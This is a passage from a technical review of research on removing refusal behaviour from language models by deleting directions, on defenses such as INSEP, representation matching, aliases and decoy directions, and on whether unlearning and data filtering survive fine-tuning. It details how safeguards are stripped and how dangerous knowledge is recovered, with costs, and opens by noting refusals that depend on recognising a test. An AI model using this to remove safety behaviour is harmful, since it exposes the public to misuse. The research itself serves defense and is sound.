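A tester who saw only the lower refusal rate could therefore badly overestimate how much of the model's caution depended on recognizing the test.

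It is also unclear how much unspoken awareness the edit removed. Feng and colleagues used a linear classifier that ranked a random test text above a random deployment text about 81% of the time. The edit lowered the classifier's score, taken before the model began reasoning about a prompt, by 1.98, but holding random neurons fixed lowered it by 1.07. They measured this drop only on test prompts. If the edit lowered the scores of ordinary prompts by the same amount, the classifier would separate the two groups as well as before.

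## Can a safety behavior be installed so that it leaves no signal to remove?

Because refusal directions are easy to delete from open models, researchers have tried to train refusal in ways that leave nothing to delete. This cannot fully succeed for a model that refuses only harmful requests, because harmful and harmless requests must differ somewhere in its representations for it to treat them differently.

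### A lower bound from selective refusal

The link between refusal rates and total variation distance, shown earlier for one pair of rates, gives a general bound. If a model refuses harmful requests with probability a and harmless ones with probability b, the distance between the groups' representations at every full cut is at least

a − b.

If the model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, the distance is at least 0.90.

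A classifier that runs the model's later layers and predicts "harmful" whenever the model refuses reaches this bound. Its balanced accuracy is ½(1 + a − b), which is 95% here. Even a cryptographic encoding can't prevent this, because anyone who has the weights also has the key.

The inequality also limits how selectively a model can refuse when a developer brings the groups closer together. If the total variation distance is at most 0.1, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests must also refuse at least 85% of harmless ones. At a distance of zero, it must refuse both groups equally often. A model therefore can't refuse selectively after distributional erasure of the information its refusals depend on. But the bound doesn't determine how easily an adversary can find the signal, or how much damage deleting it would do.

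### Where the signal can hide

A model can keep the group means equal and base its refusals on a difference in spread, as in the earlier example where it refuses whenever one coordinate is far from zero. This protects refusal from an adversary who compares only means, but an adversary who compares spreads can find the coordinate and delete it.

It is also hard to keep the means equal up to the output, because the last layer scores each possible next token with a weighted sum. Suppose every refusal starts with one token and every other answer with another. The difference between the two scores is then a linear predictor of harmfulness, and under linear guardedness its logistic loss can't be lower than that of a constant guess. A selective model could satisfy this only if its rare mistakes came with extreme scores. The problem disappears if refusals have two possible openings and other answers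 have two others, because the requests can then sit in the four quadrants of a plane, as in the earlier softmax example, with equal means and a different opening for each quadrant.

Spreading the signal over layers does not weaken it, because all positions at one layer form a full cut and must together meet the bound. Spreading it over tokens can make single positions uninformative. *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.2-1B, a small chat model. Every prompt ends with the same formatting token, so a reader of that position scores exactly 50% at the model's input, but about 95% after one layer. The signal must also be in a single vector before the model writes the word that settles whether it refuses, because the next-token scores depend only on the last layer's output at the current position. If that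 is the first word of the response, this vector alone must meet the bound.

### Shrinking the difference of means

Most attempts to delete refusal start from the difference of means. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to make that difference uninformative. It adds a small set of weights, trained to shrink the gap between harmful and harmless requests along the difference of means while preserving the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests. It measures the gap relative to the spread within each group, so scaling all representations down doesn't reduce it. Each training step uses the prompts that are currently easiest to tell apart.

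The table shows the effect at a middle layer of Llama-3.2-1B. Separation is the probability that a reader ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

| | Original model | After INSEP |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between the means | 5.06 | 0.05 |
| Separation along the difference of means | 0.997 | 0.488 |
| Separation along the best linear direction | 1.000 | 0.999 |

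The group means are almost equal, but the model is far from linear guardedness because the means still differ in some directions where each group varies very little. In four further training runs, the gap between the means fell from 5.4 to 0.08 within-group standard deviations along the difference of means, but only from 18.6 to 4.7 along the direction that best separates the groups.

Deleting the best direction did not remove the defended model's refusals either. Brugere and colleagues used a classifier to rate, from 0 to 1, how fully answers complied with harmful requests. Deleting the difference of means raised the original model's harm score to 0.54, and deleting the best direction raised it to 0.40. The defended model's score was below 0.04 in both cases. The best direction also separated the groups at the original model's first layer, before any processing related to refusal, so it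 probably tracks the content of the prompts. The defended model must still base its refusals on something, but these experiments don't identify what.

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defenses on eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They tried to bypass refusal in five ways, four that edit the weights and one that makes the model continue from an agreeable opening. The average harm score was 0.083 with INSEP, 0.499 with no defense and between 0.162 and 0.586 with the other defenses. On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP raised refusals of harmless requests from 5.1% to 6.4% and left accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at 78%. Some other defenses had lower harm scores on individual models because they had broken the model. One scored 0.003 on Llama-3.2-1B but refused 86% of harmless requests.

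These attempts estimated new directions on each defended model, but most used standard methods that were not adapted to INSEP. In a test closer to an informed attack, Brugere and colleagues let the adversary choose among the last five tokens of the prompt, because INSEP's training covers only the last one. The worst harm score on Llama-3.2-1B rose to 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Training on all five positions reduced it to 0.133. They did not test an adversary who optimizes directions against the defended model.

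### Representation matching against repeated removal

Merchan and colleagues did test such an adversary, along with one who keeps deleting directions after the first is gone. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 566 harmful requests that it already refused and 566 harmless ones that it answered, with its own responses as targets. They then added up to three penalties, in different combinations:

- Mean matching penalizes differences between the groups' mean representations at every layer.
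- Covariance matching does the same for the covariances.
- Distillation penalizes changes to the original model's next-token probabilities.

In the main test, the adversary estimated a direction, deleted it throughout the model, and repeated this on the edited model for up to 20 directions. The table shows refusal rates before any deletion on 500 harmful and 500 harmless new requests. The last column gives the number of directions deleted when the 95% confidence interval for refusal of harmful requests first fell entirely below 30%. ReFAT is an earlier defense that trains a model to keep refusing while its refusal directions are deleted.

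| Training | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 98.2% | 7.8% | 4 |
| Fine-tuning only | 98.6% | 6.2% | 5 |
| Distillation | 97.8% | 3.6% | 5 |
| Covariance matching and distillation | 96.4% | 2.8% | 4 |
| Mean matching and distillation | 95.2% | 3.6% | 11 |
| Mean matching | 92.6% | 13.8% | More than 20 |
| Mean and covariance matching | 93.0% | 52.8% | 11 |
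| ReFAT, one pass through the data | 100% | 23.8% | 9 |
| ReFAT, three passes | 100% | 21.2% | 12 |

Mean matching with distillation raised the number of directions from 4 to 11 without increasing refusals of harmless requests. MMLU accuracy was 45.7%, compared with 45.8% for the original model. Fine-tuning and distillation alone made little difference, so the gain came from mean matching. It did not require covariance matching.

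Mean matching looks even stronger without distillation, but the model trained that way refused more harmless requests. This can make the comparison misleading, because a model that refuses everything doesn't need a signal to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so an adversary has nothing to delete.

None of this training removed the signal. In every model, the best linear reader could still identify harmful requests with about 99% accuracy. For the model with mean matching and distillation, the refusal rates alone imply that some reader can reach at least 95.8% accuracy.

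A penalty also brings the means closer without making them equal. In a smaller experiment, the researchers applied mean matching while fine-tuning the 2019 language model GPT-2 on film reviews. Compared with fine-tuning alone, matching reduced the distance between the means of positive and negative reviews by 78%, but the best linear reader's accuracy fell only from 84% to 81%. LEACE, fitted to the original GPT-2's representations, reduced that accuracy to chance.

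The gain on Llama also depended on which layers the adversary could take directions from. Following earlier work, the main test excluded the last fifth of the layers. When Merchan and colleagues included them, refusal in the matched model fell clearly below 30% after the adversary removed 3 directions, the second and third of which came from the last two layers. Refusal in the original model never fell clearly below 30% within 20 directions, although the observed rate first dipped below that level after 2. By observed rates alone, the matched model took 3 directions to fall below 30% and the original took 2, compared with 11 and 3 in the main test. By the stricter criterion of falling clearly below 30%, the original model did better. Mean matching had apparently moved part of the signal to the last layers, where the model has to turn the distinction into different words.

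In another test, an optimizer searched for a set of directions whose deletion would suppress refusal while changing answers to harmless requests as little as possible. The table shows how many harmful requests each model still refused.

| Directions deleted | Original model | Mean matching and distillation | ReFAT, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| 4 | 31.2% | 22.2% | 53.0% |
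| 8 | 16.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| 16 | 26.8% | 17.6% | 75.8% |

Each row comes from a separate search, so deleting more directions sometimes left more refusals. The matched model did better than the original in two rows and worse in the other two. ReFAT resisted deletion better, but it refused 18 to 26% of harmless requests in every row. Its 75.8% in the last row probably reflects a poor search more than real resistance, since deleting half as many directions had removed more refusals.

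Results on other requests and another model were mixed. On requests from other benchmarks, the adversary, using directions found in the main test, needed 8 directions for the matched model and 1 for the original. But when Merchan and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adversary needed 1 direction for the matched model and 2 for the original, and matching raised refusals of harmless requests from 3.2% to 10.4%.

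Combining ReFAT's training method with distillation gave the best balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In a shorter training run, the combined model refused 97.0% of harmful requests and 1.6% of harmless ones, and it still refused 77.6% of harmful requests after the adversary deleted one direction. However, its MMLU accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points.

The optimizer adapted to each defended model, but it could only delete directions, and it had to delete the same ones at every layer. Merchan and colleagues trained each Llama model only once, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the results. They add that someone with the weights could find even 20 directions with little effort.

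### Misleading the estimate

Other defenses leave the refusal mechanism mostly intact and are designed to make the adversary estimate the wrong direction. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights so that layers write random vectors, or aliases, in place of the components linked to refusal. Further edits make later layers respond to the aliases as they did to the original components. The aliases carry the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, as the lower bound requires. Each edited layer has its own aliases, so deleting one direction throughout the model may miss most of them.

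Truong reports a refusal score, not a rate, and a higher score means stronger refusal. On Llama-3-8B, attempted removal lowered the score of the undefended model, which has no aliases, from 10.0 to 5.7. With aliases, the score after attempted removal was 7.8. This is a weak test because even the undefended model kept more than half of its score. On Gemma-2-9B, removal lowered the undefended model's score from 7.1 to −16.0, and with aliases the score after removal was −1.3. But the aliases also reduced Gemma's accuracy on school math problems from 56% to 34% and on MMLU from 74% to 69%. The adversary re-estimated the direction on the defended model but didn't use knowledge of the aliases.

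Brugere and colleagues tested aliases on seven models and found an average harm score of only 0.162, but the score was low partly because some output was incoherent. On Qwen2.5-7B, only 54% of answers were coherent, compared with 99% for the undefended model. They used Truong's published settings, which may not suit other models.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) instead adds a strong false signal. It edits a few neurons that contribute little to the model so that they respond to the refusal signal by outputting large vectors perpendicular to it. A refusal direction estimated by the difference of means then points mostly toward these decoys. If the estimate's refusal part has length 1 and its decoy part has length 10, its cosine similarity with the true refusal direction is about 0.1. Muhamed and colleagues prove a more general bound on this overlap for adversaries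 who delete several directions at once.

A small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. In this example, harmful requests differ from harmless ones by (1, 10) on average, and deleting that direction removes the whole difference, including the refusal part. But if an earlier deletion has removed the decoy, the difference at the later layer is (1, 0), and deleting the direction (1, 10) leaves 99% of the refusal part in place. This may be why decoys work against an adversary who estimates directions for all layers first and then deletes them together. It also suggests that an adversary who estimates again after removing the decoys can find the refusal direction.

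The experiments fit this account. After standard removal, the undefended Llama-3-8B complied with 85.1% of harmful requests, while the version with decoys complied with 1.8%. With decoys, compliance stayed at or below 8% on five other model families. Muhamed and colleagues also tested an adversary who knows about the decoys and has the defended weights, but not the original model. When this adversary re-estimated and deleted directions for up to eight rounds, compliance on Llama-3-8B reached 65%. Three defenses that fine-tune the model did about as badly, with compliance of 58% to 75%.

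The side effects on Llama-3-8B were small. Compliance with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 94.8% to 91.6%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 68.1% to 66.8%.

Using more decoys involves a trade-off. For a fixed total strength, spreading the signal evenly over k directions divides the strength of each by √k. In one test, increasing the number of decoy groups from one to four reduced compliance from 5% to 2% when the adversary deleted 16 directions at once, but raised it from 10% to 27% when the adversary deleted only one.

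### Varying how the model refuses

Chat models often start their refusals with the same few words. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) argues that this is one reason refusal depends so heavily on a single direction. Training on a refusal pushes the model's final representation toward the vector for the refusal's first token, so if every refusal starts with the same token, the pushes share a direction.

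Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is 1 when vectors all lie along one line and rises as they spread more evenly over several directions. For the first tokens used as training targets, the stable rank equals one divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 16 if 16 first tokens are equally common. In OLMo-2-1B, the differences between individual harmful requests and the average harmless one had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

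To test the effect of wording, Labunets trained copies of this model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings, and compared the copies at the point where each first refused about 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more openings had representations with a higher stable rank, and deleting the difference of means reduced their refusals by less.

This is early evidence from one small model, and the adversary deleted only one direction. Spreading refusal over several directions naturally helps against that adversary, but someone who knew about the training could delete several. Labunets did not test this. The paper describes varied refusals as unlikely to be a complete defense.

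### Making deletion costly

A defense could also tie refusal to abilities that the adversary wants to keep. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may do this by distributing refusal across many weights. When they used an automated search to edit the weights of Llama-3-8B, compliance with harmful requests reached 18% with decoys but only 1.3% with RepBend, which fine-tunes the model to reshape its representations. But compliance exceeded 80% with two other fine-tuned defenses, including ReFAT, so fine-tuning alone doesn't ensure this protection.

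Repeated removal damaged the defended models. After eight rounds, conversation quality, scored out of 10, had fallen from 7.7 to 6.2 with RepBend, from 7.4 to 5.8 with decoys and from 7.4 to 4.0 with ReFAT. An adversary would gain less from a damaged model, although the RepBend and decoy models could still hold a coherent conversation.

Mean matching offered little protection of this kind. After the optimizer deleted 16 of the 2,048 directions in the matched Llama model's representations, the model refused only 17.6% of harmful requests, but its MMLU accuracy fell by just 1.4 percentage points. Its score on math problems fell by 9.5 points when answers had to follow a fixed format, but by only 2.8 when any format was accepted, so most of that loss was in formatting. To make deletion damage the model's other abilities, a defense would have to make refusal depend on directions the model also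 uses for ordinary answers, or on so many directions that deleting them all ruins the model.

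## Does removal survive further training?

Further training can undo an edit or a safety behavior, just as deleting directions can. Anyone with a model's weights can train it further, and many people do so for harmless reasons. Neither linear erasure nor optimal-transport repair guarantees anything about the resulting model.

### Why the theorems don't cover changed weights

Both methods assume that the map from inputs to representations stays fixed. Further training changes the weights, so the edit is applied to representations it was not fitted to, and the shift can be large. Cao and colleagues found that in the chat models whose refusals weakened after harmless fine-tuning, the representation at the last token of a request had moved by a median of 0.54 times the original distance between the mean representations of harmful and harmless requests.

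A small model shows how further training can restore a concept even with the edit still in place. Suppose each input contains a concept s, equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability, and an independent standard normal variable u. The first layer outputs (s, u), an edit sets the first coordinate to zero, and the model's output is c times the second coordinate, where c is positive. The edit achieves distributional erasure because the remaining coordinate, u, is independent of s.

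Now train the model to output s, with half the squared error as the loss. Let a be the weight with which the first layer adds s to the second coordinate, initially zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to a is

E[(cu − s)cs] = −c,

so the first step of gradient descent makes a positive. The second coordinate becomes u + as, which the edit leaves alone. If a reaches 1, a reader can identify the concept with 84% balanced accuracy.

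Training can also carry a concept through a layer or token position that the edit doesn't cover. Or it can teach the model the removed information again, which matters most for factual knowledge. A model can infer gender from a biography, but a factual question doesn't contain its answer, so the model has to store the answer in its weights. As long as an edit leaves the questions distinguishable, later layers can relearn the answers from training data that contains them.

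Distributional erasure survives further training if it covers a full cut and the edit and all the weights before it stay frozen. The later layers then receive no information about the concept, and by the data processing inequality, no setting of their weights can recover it. Linear guardedness does not guarantee that later layers can't recover the concept.

### Releasing data and releasing weights

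If a hospital releases repaired representations but keeps the X-rays, recipients can train any model they like on the representations, but they can't change how the hospital computed them. More training therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee, though estimation error, drift and outside data still limit it.

If a developer releases a model's weights, however, the recipient gets the layers that precede the edit and supplies the inputs, so they can compute the unedited representations directly. They can also retrain those layers or remove the edit. If the erased concept is harmfulness, the text of the request already contains that information, so the developer has withheld nothing. A company that hosts its model and lets customers fine-tune it could keep the edit and the earlier layers frozen, although the customers would still choose the training data.

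### What unlearned image models keep

Most evidence on whether removal lasts comes from unlearning. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers and then used several published methods to make them forget entire classes. They froze the unlearned models' representations and trained a new linear classifier on the last one, using images from all the classes, including the forgotten ones. The unlearned models' own accuracy on the forgotten classes was at most 5.5%. The table shows the new classifier's accuracy on the same classes.

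| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class forgotten | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 72.1% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 72.7% | 56.5% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 62.3% | 54.7% |
| Retrained without the classes | 77.4% | 60.9% | 30.4% |

The retrained model in the last row never saw the forgotten class, but its representations still supported 77.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Features learned from other images are often good enough to separate a new class. The first unlearning method, which trains the model to give the forgotten images random labels, scored 92.5%, so only the 15-point difference suggests that the unlearned model kept something. SCRUB and NegGrad+ left the class harder to separate than retraining did. The evidence of retained information is much stronger on Tiny-ImageNet,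 where all four methods scored at least 24 points above retraining.

Gao and colleagues trace the gap between outputs and representations to the last layer, where unlearning turns the forgotten class's weights away from its mean representation. Updating only this layer worked about as well as updating the whole network by the usual measures. When they used random labels to unlearn a CIFAR-10 class, accuracy on that class fell to zero and accuracy on the others stayed at 93.4%, although every representation was unchanged.

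One proposal is to tie each class's output weights to its mean representation, so that unlearning has to change the representations. Combined with UNSIR, this lowered the new classifier's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class from 85.3% to 31.2%, but it raised the model's own accuracy on that class from 0.5% to 12.9%. The 31.2% is also far below what retraining without the class achieves, so the method made the class harder to learn than it is for a model that has never seen it.

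### Recovery from unrelated data

Language models can regain unlearned knowledge when they are trained further on data that don't contain it. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B to unlearn biology, chemistry and physics in turn by raising its loss on each. Unlearning biology lowered the model's accuracy on biology questions from 64.0% to 36.3%, but that accuracy rose to 41.1% after it unlearned chemistry and to 44.7% after physics. The updates for the later subjects partly reversed those for biology.

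Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, studied which kind of data triggers such recovery. They used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, and made a model unlearn ten of them. They then trained it on one of two harmless datasets and asked for the ten authors' full names. The first dataset had other questions about the same ten authors and included their names. The second asked for the names of different authors, in nearly the same wording as the test.

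The second dataset consistently restored more of the forgotten information. After 50 steps of unlearning with one common method, it restored forgotten names within a few updates, while the first restored none even after many. Yoon and colleagues conclude that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. They attribute an earlier finding in favor of topic partly to unequal amounts of training. With equal training, meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge of Harry Potter as text about the books did. Paraphrasing the questions in many ways before unlearning them suppressed the effect.

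### Recovery or new teaching?

Accuracy can rise after further training even if the knowledge had been removed. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known the other authors, but its accuracy on questions about them improved too. The questions apparently contain patterns that help a model guess, so a relearning test that uses them would show recovery even if unlearning had been perfect.

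Tests that use optimized prompts have a similar weakness, because the prompt itself could contain the answers. Feng and colleagues calculate that a 100-token prompt can hold about 1,500 bits, and that 1,430 bits are enough to encode the correct answers such a prompt seemed to draw out of an unlearned model. Accuracy also depends on the answer format. One prompt brought accuracy on biology questions to 53.9% when the model chose a letter, but only to 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Feng and colleagues recommend that every test state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information it may add, and report results in several formats.

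The best way to tell whether further training taught the knowledge anew or recovered what remained is to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. If that model improves as quickly as the unlearned one, the training taught the knowledge. Something remained if the unlearned model improves much faster. The Phi-1.5 experiment provides half of this comparison, and the retrained image models provide a similar baseline for representations.

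Some results don't need this control. Yoon and colleagues' second dataset didn't contain the forgotten names, and a model is very unlikely to guess an invented full name exactly. Feng and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology. Its accuracy rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%, after training on just five examples from the data the model was meant to keep. Five examples could teach the model the required answer format, but they could hardly teach it the biology.

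### Methods designed to resist retraining

Some newer unlearning methods try to make their changes harder to reverse. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from the principal components of a model's representations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the representations vary along them. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning mostly changed the first few components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. The later components changed less but also recovered less during retraining.

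They explain this with a simplified model of training in which the effect of each weight change is linear. If σ² is the variance along a component, the share of the change that T steps of retraining reverse is about

1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where c is a positive constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. When retraining has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 4.5% along the second. But 100 times as many steps would reverse 99% there as well, so this formula predicts a delay. Xiao and colleagues add a separate argument that the updates along minor components tend to cancel across examples, which could make the changes last longer.

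Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components before computing the unlearning loss. CIR, an earlier method, removes dominant components from the weight updates. They tested MCU by unlearning a set of facts, retraining the model on 80% of them and measuring its accuracy on the other 20%, which they chose to share as little information as possible with the rest. The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to dangerous uses of biology and computing, where guessing scores 25%.

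| Method | Cybersecurity: unlearned | Cybersecurity: retrained | Biology: unlearned | Biology: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base method | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| With MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| With both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The original model scored 57.6% and 64.0%, so retraining almost completely undid the base method on cybersecurity. MCU alone helped little, and most of the improvement came from CIR. With both, accuracy after retraining was near chance on biology, and general knowledge was almost unaffected.

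Knowledge can also survive in parts of the model that unlearning usually ignores. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) edit the token embeddings, the vectors a model first uses to represent each token. Their method, EMBER, finds directions shared by tokens related to a topic and subtracts them from those tokens' embeddings, changing at most 0.14% of the vocabulary. They tested it on 18 topics by retraining each edited model on a few paragraphs about the topic.

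On Llama-3.1-8B, where the unedited model scored 84%, adding EMBER to two existing methods lowered accuracy after retraining from 70% to 47% and from 76% to 52%. Combining EMBER with Suslik and colleagues' own edit of the middle layers lowered it to 35%, only six points above the accuracy before retraining, but also reduced accuracy on similar topics from 92% to 76%. EMBER leaves the model's output matrix unedited. Some models use the same matrix for input and output, and Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that in those models the untouched copy could in principle restore the removed information. Ordinary retraining of one such model, Gemma-2-2B, showed no sign of this.

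Wu and colleagues insert projections after some of the network's layers to delete a few directions linked to the unwanted subject. After five passes of training on related biology topics, their model answered 38.3% of the unlearned questions correctly, compared with 50.6% for the best alternative. They call the projections irreversible. A projection does destroy the component it deletes, but the protection lasts only while the projection stays in place and the earlier layers don't learn to encode the information in other directions.

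### Keeping knowledge out during pretraining

A developer can avoid leftover knowledge by keeping it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dual-use biology before training several language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood. Filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

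Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies in the prompt. None of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and such information.

Filtering has proved cheap to undo in specialized models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and barely changed their predictions for other proteins. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance in every model. The computing cost rose with model size but was only $47 to $79 for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep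 Ignorance* would cost about $50, assuming suitable data are available.

Filters can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that this gives a better balance between lost and preserved abilities, and that it becomes more effective in larger models.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) go further and train against the unwanted knowledge during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the model's loss on some of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens of fine-tuning it needed to predict such text as well as a model trained on all the documents.

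| Millions of tokens to recover | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

The unlearning method was RMU, which pushes representations of unwanted text toward a random vector. It was applied to a filtered model, so the table shows how little RMU added to filtering, not how well it removes knowledge that a model already has. Suppression multiplied the tokens needed by 20 in the largest model, with almost no loss on general text but somewhat worse performance on biology questions.

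All the models recovered before the test ended, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

One side experiment shows that a model's performance before retraining doesn't reliably indicate how well removal will survive it. An optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, keeps running averages of past updates. When ordinary training and suppression shared these averages, the smallest model's loss on medical text rose by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when each had its own. Yet the two versions needed almost the same amount of fine-tuning to recover, respectively 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as with filtering alone.

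### Deleting directions during fine-tuning

Direction ablation can also influence what a model learns from new data. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to judge job applications, using examples that favor men. The company could delete the gender direction v from the representations at every training step and stop deleting it once training ends.

If a later layer computes w·(x − (v·x)v), the gradient with respect to w has no component along v, so the layer doesn't learn to use that direction from these updates. The gradient passed back to earlier layers has no component along v either. Erasing a concept from the training data has a similar purpose, as in the experiments where LEACE slowed learning.

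This argument covers only one direction at one point in the model. If the company's estimate differs from the true difference of means, part of the gap remains, and training can use it. The model may also learn the preference from correlated features, such as hobbies. When the company stops deleting v, the model again uses gender in any way it did before fine-tuning. Later fine-tuning without the deletion could still teach the preference.

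ReFAT, a defense against direction removal, uses the same technique for the opposite purpose, to make refusal depend less on the deleted directions.

### How long safety training lasts

Refusal can weaken quickly even when nobody is trying to remove it. Experiments by Cao and colleagues show which kinds of harmless data weaken it most. The table covers seven chat models, each trained three times on each dataset, using 1,600 examples and a method that adds a small set of trainable weights. Refusal again counts as weakened if harmful compliance rises by at least 10 points.

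| Training data | Runs with weakened refusal | Median rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |

Training on two other datasets, school math and medical exam questions, mostly changed compliance by only a few points, but the math problems raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance by 23 to 35 points. Training all the weights of two models on the instruction datasets did more damage, leaving compliance at 41% to 84%. Repeating a run with the same model and data could change the result by up to 26 points.

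In runs that ended with weakened refusal, compliance rose by 22 points, 9 of them within the first 200 examples. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites cases in which as few as 100 examples were enough for the full effect. It argues that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that turns recognition of harm into refusal. That explanation fits the earlier finding that harmful requests stayed linearly detectable in the fine-tuned models.

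### What a durability guarantee would have to state

The erasure theorems say what a reader can infer from fixed representations. A guarantee of durability would have to say what a person can achieve by training the model. Let C(M, D, τ) be the least training that brings model M to performance τ using data D. A guarantee would then have the form

C(M, D, τ) ≥ B,

where B is a training budget in tokens, computing operations or money.

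Experiments can't establish such a bound by themselves. Each successful recovery shows only that C is no larger than the amount of training used, and someone may find a method that needs less. Glarou and Jaggi brought their measurements closer to C by choosing the fine-tuning settings that gave the fastest recovery for each model. A failed recovery is evidence only about the procedures the researchers tried.

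The data D matter as much as the budget. Yoon and colleagues found large differences between two harmless datasets, and the tests of MCU and EMBER gave the model related facts or text about the topic. Recovery may be much harder for someone who has to collect the removed data than for someone who can download them.

The amount of further training an edited model needs to relearn the knowledge can be divided by the amount needed by a model that never had it. A ratio well below 1 means that the edited model kept something useful for relearning, and a ratio above 1 means that it needs more training than the other model. Suppression reached a ratio of about 20.

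Dividing instead by the compute needed to train a model from scratch shows how much the released weights help. This ratio can't exceed 1, because anyone can ignore the weights and start over. The table gives rough values, based on the share of pretraining tokens or, for the protein model, on the usual estimate of pretraining compute. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations.

| Model | Measure of recovery | Fine-tuning | Share of pretraining |
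|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering, 1B parameters | Loss on medical text | 0.10M tokens | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression, 1B | Loss on medical text | 2.09M tokens | 0.01% |
| Maiwald and colleagues, filtering, 3B | Loss on viral proteins | 14–24 exaFLOPs | 0.2–0.4% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering, 6.9B | Biology knowledge | Up to 300M tokens | 0.05% |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the measures of recovery differ. A model may become good at predicting medical text long before it can answer difficult questions about it. But even the longest recovery took less than half a percent of the original training, so someone with suitable data avoids almost all the training needed to build a model.

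For refusal, the guarantee would instead be that after any training within budget B on a stated kind of data, the model still refuses at least a share a of harmful requests and at most a share b of harmless ones. The guarantee would have to specify the kind of data because training on 1,600 math problems left refusal intact in most of the models Cao and colleagues tested, while training on the same number of general instructions usually weakened it.
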